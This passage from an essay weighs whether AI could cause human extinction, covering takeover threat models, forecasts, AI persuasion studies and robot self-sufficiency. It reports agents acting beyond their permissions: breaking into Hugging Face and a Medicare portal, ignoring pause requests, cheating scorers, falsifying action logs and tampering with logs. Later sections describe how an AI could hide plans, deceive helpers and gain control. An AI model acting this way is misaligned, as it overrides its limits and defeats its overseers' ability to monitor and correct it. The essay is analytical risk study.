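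The team also considered an attacker who combined several methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise finds combinations more plausible than single causes, but still calls total extinction "a very high bar". How much a second method adds depends on whether it reaches the people the first one missed. Two completely independent disasters that each killed 99.9% of people would leave 8,000 alive. If the same remote communities escaped both, 8 million would survive. Isolation protects people from many different dangers, so treating the disasters as independent would probably exaggerate the number of deaths.

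Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would need to have the objective of causing human extinction.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
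- It would need to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps even by accident.

### Why only three technologies?

The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three technologies people already know. In the Observatory's view, the team had tried to predict how something vastly smarter than they were would think and act. The Observatory also argues that an AI would probably take control before it killed anyone.

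The first objection is logically correct, since a fourth method could work even if these three were hopeless. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who is not especially confident that AI will kill us, writes that technologies nobody has developed yet "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction".

But the Observatory doesn't name another method, and some readers wanted one. A commenter on LessWrong wrote, "You could have done with a concrete example." Another reader argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked whether the first step shouldn't be to cite one strategy as a counterexample. This request is reasonable, because the hypothesis is that nobody can describe such a scenario, so a single good description would refute it. The Observatory answered that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, which shifts the difficulty to how an AI would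 gain control.

Someone could give a counterexample without creating an information hazard by describing a type of cause from which nobody could hide and explaining why known physics allows it, without saying how to bring it about. Vermeer's team did roughly this with deliberate climate change. The Observatory's reply discusses the nuclear and biological scenarios in some detail but does not discuss the climate result, which the team considered a possible refutation.

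That result makes it harder to claim that human extinction is physically impossible with familiar kinds of technology, but it doesn't show that an AI could kill everyone. A proponent who uses it as a counterexample would also have to address whether an AI could obtain the factories and keep people from interfering.

The wording of the hypothesis makes it easy to overstate what the study found, because the hypothesis could be true even if the risk were very high. Most people would find a scenario with a 30% chance of killing everyone terrifying, but it wouldn't be "conclusively" an extinction threat, so it wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

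The study gives good reason to doubt that nuclear war alone would cause extinction. Its finding about isolated communities also applies to unknown weapons. Nanobots, for example, would have to reach people in the Arctic and on small islands before anyone found a defence. A proponent can imagine machines that spread everywhere by themselves, but that ability is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the technology being new.

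Of the four capabilities, control over physical systems and survival without people seem necessary for almost any route to extinction. The other two depend more on the scenarios the team chose. An AI already in control might not need to deceive anyone or to aim at extinction. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but proponents usually expect people to die as a side effect of something the AI does on purpose.

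Vermeer also argues that society shouldn't halt AI development, since people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The study can't settle that, because whether to accept a risk depends on its size and on what people would gain, and the team estimated neither. Vermeer says the team doubted whether numerical forecasts of extinction were useful for making policy.

### Catastrophe forecasts and extinction forecasts

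Other researchers have collected such forecasts anyway. Like Bengio's 20%, many of the figures cover more than extinction. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 areas of risk. They judged that, under current trends, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths would leave about 99.99% of humanity alive, and a financial loss might kill nobody.

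Surveys that mention extinction can combine it with disempowerment. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the source of the 38% figure for an "extremely bad" outcome, also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that, depending on the wording, up to 51.4% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, but the survey doesn't show how many of them were thinking of extinction.

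Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI catastrophe and AI extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Participants discussed the questions in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. AI extinction meant that AI either wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people, so the definition allows for a few survivors. About 99.99994% of a population of 8 billion would have to die to meet it.

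Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. That phrase would also describe the superforecasters' figure for 2030, which is one in a million.

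The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters put it at a little under a fifth of theirs. These ratios give only a rough idea of how often participants expected a catastrophe to end in extinction, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, about a fifth of their figure for AI. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone, probably because an AI, unlike a bomb, could search for survivors.

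Many participants doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down every human. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down people in remote places than to exterminate the world's raccoons, since neither could threaten it and the search would take a lot of resources.

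This is a good argument against extinction as a by-product of a fight for control. An AI that wanted to prevent people from switching it off would focus on armies and engineers and could leave fishing villages alone. The argument is weaker if the AI keeps expanding. Raccoons survive because people have left them somewhere to live, but people have driven many other harmless species extinct by taking over their habitat. Some participants therefore expected an AI to use up resources that humans need or make the environment uninhabitable. Others said an AI could reach remote communities with technologies nobody has thought of yet, which is possible but gives critics little to examine.

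The low numbers also partly reflect doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100 and was 7% for 2200. The follow-up questions covered extinction from any cause and didn't define it precisely, so the earlier and later figures aren't strictly comparable.

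Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower chances of extinction. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though there were only five AI experts in this group. Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have done well because they know each other's opinions.

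Later results don't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. Those questions covered less than three years, and someone can predict such events well without any special insight into human extinction.

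The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer figures for catastrophe from a survey in May and June 2026, which used the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030, the figure rises to 10%. In the second case, experts expect AI to account for about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale. Some experts thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

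The institute's summary of the survey has no separate forecast for extinction. In 2022, experts put the risk of extinction at about a quarter of the risk of catastrophe. If that ratio were right, the 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2.5%. But the experts were forecasting from what they understood of AI then, and the ratio could be quite different for much more capable machines. None of the figures measures the feasibility premise on its own. A forecaster could give a low probability because they think killing everyone is too difficult, or because they expect that AI won't want to.

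## Secrecy and human helpers

Making something lethal and getting it to everyone would take time, and for much of that time people could still stop the AI. It would start on other people's computers, so anyone who noticed the preparations in time could cut its power or warn the authorities. Until it had robots, it would also need people to rent buildings, move equipment and do laboratory work, and any of them might talk. That is why Vermeer's team at RAND counted deceiving or persuading people, and avoiding detection for long enough, among the capabilities an AI would need.

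An AI that recruits more human helpers gets the work done sooner, but each helper who understands the purpose could reveal it. Relying on a few people makes the plan easier to keep secret but slower, which leaves more time for someone to discover it.

### Followers, employees and people who don't know

Critics doubt that an AI could get enough people to work for it. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler changed the world because huge numbers of people followed their orders. Critics attribute that obedience less to intelligence than to personal presence, powerful speeches and earlier successes, and they don't see how an AI that communicates by text or video would inspire the same loyalty. The AI could use a human front man, but then it would depend on him, and he could turn against it.

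An AI without loyal helpers could pay or threaten people instead, but governments could freeze its bank accounts and blockade any territory it held. Critics point out that Vladimir Putin rules a large country and still struggles to impose his will on its neighbours, and that an AI would find it hard to gain even that much power.

Critics also ask where the AI's social skills would come from. People learn these skills over years of dealing with others, and plenty of highly intelligent people never become good at them. The critics complain that many discussions of takeover define the AI as having such skills without explaining why a general ability to plan and solve problems would bring them.

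Proponents reply that many people in history have ruled without an official title because the official rulers were loyal to them. But official rulers sometimes rebelled, which is what critics expect an AI's front man to do. Proponents have a better answer about social skills. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models then talk with millions of people, so they get more practice at conversation than any human could. People also form attachments to them easily. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that one of the company's chatbots, much weaker than today's, was sentient.

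An AI might not need loyal helpers. Someone who rents out a warehouse or makes a machine part doesn't have to admire the customer or even know who they are. A reader commenting on another of Lee's articles in Understanding AI pointed out that anybody can earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. Another said that warehouse workers already follow a computer's instructions about what to pack. On this view, an AI could use systems that millions of people trust and would need no conspirators.

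Lee answered by imagining an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that wants to build an army. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and learn the factory's purpose. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. On an uninhabited island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world might stay hidden, but Lee thought they could produce only small arms, and that winning a global war takes heavy equipment from larger sites.

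This argument is convincing against the idea of a secret army. It is weaker against a plan that needs only a few rooms, and proponents would expect a superintelligence to prefer such a plan because it would be easier to hide. But a few rooms can't hold the power stations and chip factories that the AI would need after everyone was dead. It would have to build those openly under some pretext, or get people to build them for their own reasons.

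An AI can also keep helpers ignorant of its purpose only if the steps it gives them look ordinary. The experienced scientists who would be most useful to it are the people most likely to recognise what a project is for. Beginners would be easier to fool, but most of the beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues couldn't complete the core tasks even with a chatbot's help.

### How persuasive current systems are

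*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people in written conversations, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. The conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

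The researchers tried to give the AI strong opponents. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find the most persuasive members of the public. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best debater could win £1,000. The table shows how many points each human group moved people's opinions, compared with the non-political chat, and how many more points the AI moved them.

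| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters tried again after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI. In the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

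Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The experiments therefore don't show that AI has special insight into people's weaknesses, the kind of manipulation that takeover stories often describe. But they are evidence that people are bad at noticing false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up. That would help an AI whose helpers have to believe a cover story.

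In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from helping with a crime. The participants gave to a respected charity after a roughly ten-minute conversation, and nobody had to hide the gift, take a risk or return the next day. A person who knowingly helped an AI might have to work for months, lie to colleagues and family, and risk prison.

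Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But an AI could talk to a helper every day, and the experiments can't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

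An AI that could approach thousands of people would need to find only a few who were willing, so its average effect on people isn't quite what matters for recruitment. But anyone who refused might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand would agree to help with a serious crime and one in a hundred of the others would go to the police. The AI could then expect about ten reports for every recruit, and its chance of approaching a thousand people without being reported would be about 1 in 23,000. A careful AI would choose its targets better than at random.

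Hiding the purpose of an AI's request seems more dangerous than looking for willing criminals, because someone who accepts an ordinary-looking job has nothing to report.

At least one AI system has tried to persuade a real person to do something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model went outside the simulation and pressed the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, apparently without success. Anthropic said the model was very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after being told that real developers were involved. Software maintainers are probably harder to fool than most people, because they review strangers' code all the time.

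### Secret programmes run by people

Large organisations have kept dangerous work hidden for years. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and ran for about three years before President Harry Truman announced it in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet spies had told Moscow about it long before then. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued for well over a decade after the country signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972. A scientist from the programme who defected in 1989 gave Western governments a detailed account of it, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

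These cases count against the claim that somebody will always expose a big secret project in time. But both programmes belonged to states, which could imprison people who talked and didn't have to hide from their own police. Insiders told foreign governments about both, and the work went on because those governments couldn't simply shut it down. An AI without a state's support would have to hide from every government, including that of the country where its computers were.

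The purpose is much harder to keep secret when more people know it. If *N* people know it and each independently has a chance *q* of exposing it each year, the chance that it stays secret for *T* years is (1 − *q*)^(*NT*). If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of keeping the secret for five years is about 90% with 20 people and below 1% with 1,000. The Manhattan Project had far more than 1,000 staff, so either the chance of exposure per person must have been much lower, or far fewer people knew the purpose.

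An AI could also use copies of itself in place of many of the people who would otherwise need to know its plans. Copies have no families to confide in and cannot defect to another country. They might still disagree with one another or make mistakes that expose the others, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on both.

### What AI agents did unnoticed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It had meant to keep them off the internet, and most were supposed to work alone. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

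OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to 12 May, when an agent left an unauthorised message for other agents. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the system and incidentally deleted the messages, but the agents were exchanging new ones by 8 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July and identified its own agents as the attackers the next day, a week after the main attack and almost ten weeks after the first message.

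*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they investigated the agents' behaviour. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

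Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 report described a takeover by a model called Alex, was one of the investigators. She says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised messaging and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She thinks the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier.

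Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. They wouldn't need to recruit people at first, because the company's employees would keep the computers running for their own reasons. This is a serious answer to the critics' doubts about human helpers, but it is still a forecast of what agents could do.

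Her own findings also show that these agents were far from running a careful conspiracy. She says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. About 7% of the transcripts contained a false record of an agent's actions, but those seemed to be small tests aimed at the automated scorer, and many were fairly obvious. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the correct answer, which didn't improve their scores. Copies can evidently have doubts, but they can also push one another to ignore them. At one point an agent stopped because it had no permission to interfere with an outside system, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

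The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of several incidents that came to light that year. In June, an OpenAI agent doing harmless research into public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI's warning to the Australian agency went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

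| Incident | When it happened | When people found or disclosed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test | May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after a newspaper asked | Associated Press |
| Agents of uncertain origin tried and failed to get into a Canadian archive's website | 28 May and 9 June | Outside researchers reported it on 28 September | Associated Press |
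| An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September | Information Age |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | OpenAI |
| An Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | 18 July | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October | Associated Press |

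Some of these dates are when a company told the public, which may be long after it found out. Even so, proponents can fairly say that AI systems acted without permission for days or weeks before anyone understood what they were doing. Some of this happened inside a leading AI company, and the agents made little effort to hide from people. A more capable system that did try could presumably stay hidden for longer.

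Critics can reply that none of these systems was trying to cause mass harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the one in Australia was trying to get figures on health spending. Many of the incidents happened during tests with weakened safeguards or faulty isolation, and some critics of the industry blame the companies' poor security more than the AI's abilities. People also discovered these cases, and OpenAI has since promised to monitor its agents more closely.

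The delays don't all measure the same thing, either. The agent in Australia got in during the early hours of one morning, and OpenAI found no sign that it kept its access. A brief break-in can go unnoticed for eight weeks much more easily than a project that keeps growing over that time. The activity inside OpenAI was more like such a project, and it became heavy enough to cause an outage, but the staff who fixed the outage didn't realise what had caused it. All of this took place on computers. No agent had to rent a building, order materials or explain itself to a local official, so the incidents are weak evidence of how long an AI could hide physical work.

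The known cases of AI misbehaviour are a minimum, and they tend to be the ones that were easiest to find. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations only after it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Companies could estimate how much they miss by planting staged misbehaviour in their own records and checking how much of it their monitors catch. They would learn a good deal about today's agents, but less about a superintelligence, which might hide in ways the testers hadn't thought of.

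## Running without people, and taking control first

An AI that kept its plan secret and killed everyone would still need electricity. People run the power stations, repair the grid, make the chips and replace broken hardware in data centres. If the AI killed them before machines could do this work, it might soon stop running. Most published scenarios assume that machines will be able to do it by then, without explaining how.

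The problem deters only an AI that wants to keep running. An AI that wanted people dead for its own sake, or that could finish its task in an afternoon, might accept its own end. It would then have more options, because it could use methods that also wreck the economy. The standard argument can't rely on such an AI, because the AI it describes has some other aim and would usually fail at that aim if it stopped running.

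### Why the robots have to come first

Some proponents argue that robots are the central requirement. Without them, an AI could kill everyone and then shut down, or rule people and make them do the work. To run a world without people, it needs machines that can do every necessary physical job.

Molecular nanotechnology would be ideal for an AI that had to run without people, because the tiny machines would need neither people nor the power grid. This helps explain why it appears in so many takeover stories. But many people think that nanotechnology is unlikely to work and that an extreme superintelligence is unlikely to exist, and a story that needs both seems even less likely.

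One proponent tried to do without either. In this version, an AI secretly takes over a single country and governs through human figureheads. Robots there build more robots, and the AI attacks the rest of the world only once the robots can replace human workers. The proponent guesses that the building would take about a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. That seems very fast, since companies usually need two years or more to build one advanced chip factory, with help from suppliers in many countries. The proponent also admits that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy, and that it would be hard to hide. Concealment was easy in the older stories because they relied on nanotechnology.

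The timing of an attack also matters. In the *Terminator* films, the computer Skynet starts a nuclear war when it has only a few machines of its own. The war would have destroyed most of the factories that could have built more.

### Rebuilding from scrap

Other proponents think an AI would need very little hardware to manage without people. One proposed a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots.

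The robots go from house to house collecting chips and solar panels, and each new pair of chip and panel runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels can last thirty years, and chips reportedly last for decades, especially if kept cool and free of dust. For about $20,000, students have built clumsy robots that can vacuum a room and cook a meal. Making new chips would be the hardest part, but the AI would have plenty of time. Our chip industry is complicated partly because companies compete on cost, and an AI could use slower, simpler methods that no company would pay for.

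A critic replied that such equipment depends on modern supply chains and would fail within weeks or months without them. The critic expected the power grid to collapse within days and generators to be useless after about two weeks, and thought an AI that hadn't automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

The proponent pointed out that the solar panels were there so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. The critic had missed this, and then agreed that the AI could rebuild, although slowly and with difficulty. So the claim about weeks or months is a good objection to an AI in a large data centre that runs on grid power, but it is much weaker against an AI small enough to run on rooftop solar panels.

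A superintelligence's computing needs determine which of these it would resemble. The proponent assumed roughly one chip for each human-level copy. Other people think controlling each robot would take thousands of chips, and in the Sable story the AI needs 200,000 chips to think. An AI like Sable couldn't run on a few solar panels, and two robots might not be able to reach enough working chips to restore it to its former level.

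The robots would also have to maintain their numbers using salvaged parts. Another reader suspected that each generation built from old car parts would be less reliable and less precise than the one before, while the work wore out the original machines. The workforce lasts only if each robot builds, on average, at least one working replacement before it breaks down. If the average is 1.2, a thousand robots become about 6,200 after ten generations. If it is 0.8, only about 107 are left. Starting with more robots protects the AI from accidents, but the workforce still dies out if the average stays below one.

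The supply of old chips would run down more slowly. If the AI could reach 100 million of them and 5% failed every year, almost 8 million would still work after fifty years. These numbers are only illustrations, but worn-out robots would probably be a problem long before a shortage of chips.

The most generous assumption in the thought experiment is that everybody dies at once. An attack that killed 99.9% of people would leave 8 million survivors, and two robots couldn't stop them from disconnecting a solar panel. A small group of machines might keep running after everyone had died, but it would be in a weak position if it had to kill the survivors while it rebuilt.

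### How many robots there are

An AI that started with millions of capable robots would have a much easier time. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

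Five million robots is about one for every 1,600 people. If the total kept growing by 9% a year, the world would need almost sixty years to reach one robot for every ten people. If it doubled every year, as *The industrial explosion* imagines for robot factories that copy themselves, the world would get there in a little over seven years. The recent trend is a poor guide if AI transforms manufacturing, but that transformation would be very visible.

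Most industrial robots are also unsuited to running infrastructure without people. A typical one stands in a fixed place, repeats a few movements, and needs people to set it up and repair it. An AI that had to keep today's power stations and mines running would need machines that can move around places built for people and deal with unexpected faults.

Humanoid robots might eventually do this. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). They are mostly used for specialised tasks and often need a person to control them remotely. The federation lists safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles to wider use. The need for remote control would be less of an obstacle for a superintelligence, which could take the human operator's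 place. But it would still have to cope with clumsy hands and frequent repairs.

Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) quotes the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, as saying that many of these robots weren't doing productive work. Research institutes and companies had bought them to collect data for training AI. Carmakers were testing them, often fewer than ten to a plant. Bank of America's researchers nevertheless expect manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

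Robots themselves need a supply chain. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, quotes Elon Musk as saying that nearly all the components of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, are new and that nobody has built a supply chain for them yet.

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 almost certainly couldn't keep modern industry going. It might survive on salvage if it needed very little computing, but it would be taking a large risk when it could wait instead. The figures are much weaker evidence about 2035. Robot sales alone also won't show when the danger begins, because a robot economy can fail for lack of a single ability. If robots can do everything except repair the machines that print chips, the AI still needs the people who do that. A better measure would be how long a power station, a mine and a chip factory can each run with nobody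 there, and how quickly those times are increasing.

### Reasons to wait

Until machines can replace human workers, a hostile AI has good reasons to keep people alive and stay on good terms with them. It may do best by working hard and honouring its agreements, which is how Bostrom expects a weak AI with hostile goals to behave. If it has to wait for robots, it can help us build them.

An AI might not need to hide data centres that robots maintain, because companies would gladly buy them for their lower running costs. One proponent expects the robot part of the economy to outgrow the human part and become the highest bidder for land, security and political influence. When the AIs eventually want the remaining land, people might experience losing it less as a war than as eviction by a powerful landlord. The proponent compares this to the enclosures in early modern England, when landowners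 fenced off common land and the villagers who had used it could do little to stop them.

By that stage the off switch might be useless. If robots grow the food and run the hospitals, shutting them all down would hurt people about as much as it hurt the AI.

Waiting is risky for the AI as well. Its developers might discover what it wants, or replace it with a newer model that wants something else. A rival AI might become stronger. An AI that expected to lose its chance could attack early, despite poor odds, and kill many people even if it failed. It could also offer people a deal, such as honest work in return for a guarantee that nobody would delete it. Its choice would depend on how much it dislikes risk, which nobody can work out from its intelligence alone.

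### Control before killing

If an AI has reason to wait and gain control of industry first, at first it needs only a way to reach a position from which people can't remove it, not a plan for killing everyone. This is the most important reply to the demand for a workable plan, and proponents give several versions of it.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that Vermeer's team, in the RAND study, asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, whereas conquerors usually win by killing enough people to make the rest give up. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of around 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI had similar control over humanity, it could bring about extinction by any method and at any speed, with billions of years to do it.

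The example shows that deaths are a bad measure of how hard a conquest is, but it leaves out most of what caused the surrender. The German army had already invaded the country, and its commanders threatened to bomb other cities. The Dutch gave up because an enemy with far more soldiers and aircraft had convinced them that they would lose. An AI would have to acquire something equally convincing before killing 0.01% of a population would make the rest surrender.

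Surrender also made sense for most Dutch people because they expected to live through the occupation. People who believed that an AI would kill them anyway would have little to gain by giving up, so the AI would have to hide its intention to kill them or not yet have formed one. The occupation lasted only five years because outside armies defeated Germany, and an AI would face the same danger unless it controlled the whole world.

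The occupiers then deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, using Dutch population records and the help of Dutch officials. This is the strongest support for the Observatory's argument, because control made killing on that scale much easier than it would have been from outside. Even with that control, the occupiers didn't find everyone, and thousands of people survived in hiding in a small, densely populated country.

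In another version of the reply, the AI takes control without anyone knowing there is anything to surrender to. This version is modeled on Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged machinery at an Iranian nuclear site while the technicians' screens showed normal readings. An AI company starts to rely on an AI adviser that it doesn't fully understand. The advice is excellent, so the company keeps the adviser secret from its competitors, which end up relying on the same AI or its allies. Rival countries then automate their economies and armies to keep up. By the time the machines attack people, the AI controls what is shown on every screen that might have warned them. The takeover could take twenty years, and its author thinks the AI would find it harder to automate the economy than to kill people.

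Stuxnet deceived people at a single site, and outside researchers found it after it had spread to other computers. An AI would have to deceive people who use different instruments and don't trust one another, including people who can walk into a factory and look. That deception would be easier if nearly all of them relied on AI to interpret what they saw, and the story assumes they eventually would.

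In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that involves no attack and possibly no deception. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over that work, institutions can prosper without most people, who then lose their bargaining power. For example, a government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. No AI has to plan this, because each employer and ministry only has to choose the cheaper or better option, and those that refuse lose out to competitors.

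Both of these slow versions handle the problem of human helpers better than a secret army does. Police officers already arrest people because a computer shows a warrant, and most employees follow their managers' instructions without asking where the instructions came from. If an AI gave better business advice than any human executive, shareholders would want companies to follow it, and few politicians would want to forbid that.

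### A different claim

The control-first reply succeeds against one form of the feasibility objection, the claim that extinction is impossible because nobody can describe a weapon that kills everyone. An AI might take control first and choose a method decades later. People could recognize that they had lost control without knowing what that method would be, just as people in 1940 could see that the Netherlands had lost control of its future without knowing how the occupation would end.

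But the reply is a substantial concession, because a takeover that waits twenty years for robots is compatible with mukashi's denial of a sudden extinction. Someone who starts by defending sudden death and moves to slow takeover when pressed has changed the claim. This complaint doesn't apply to proponents such as Karnofsky, who argued for a broader kind of defeat from the start.

The difficulty also moves to how the AI gains control, which can be easy to miss because "control" has more than one meaning. If control means being able to do anything to people, as the Observatory defines it, an AI that has it can certainly kill everyone, but gaining it is nearly as hard as gaining the ability to kill everyone. If control means that AIs run most companies and advise most governments, it is much easier to gain, but people would still be doing some of the work and might refuse orders that would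 obviously lead to their deaths.

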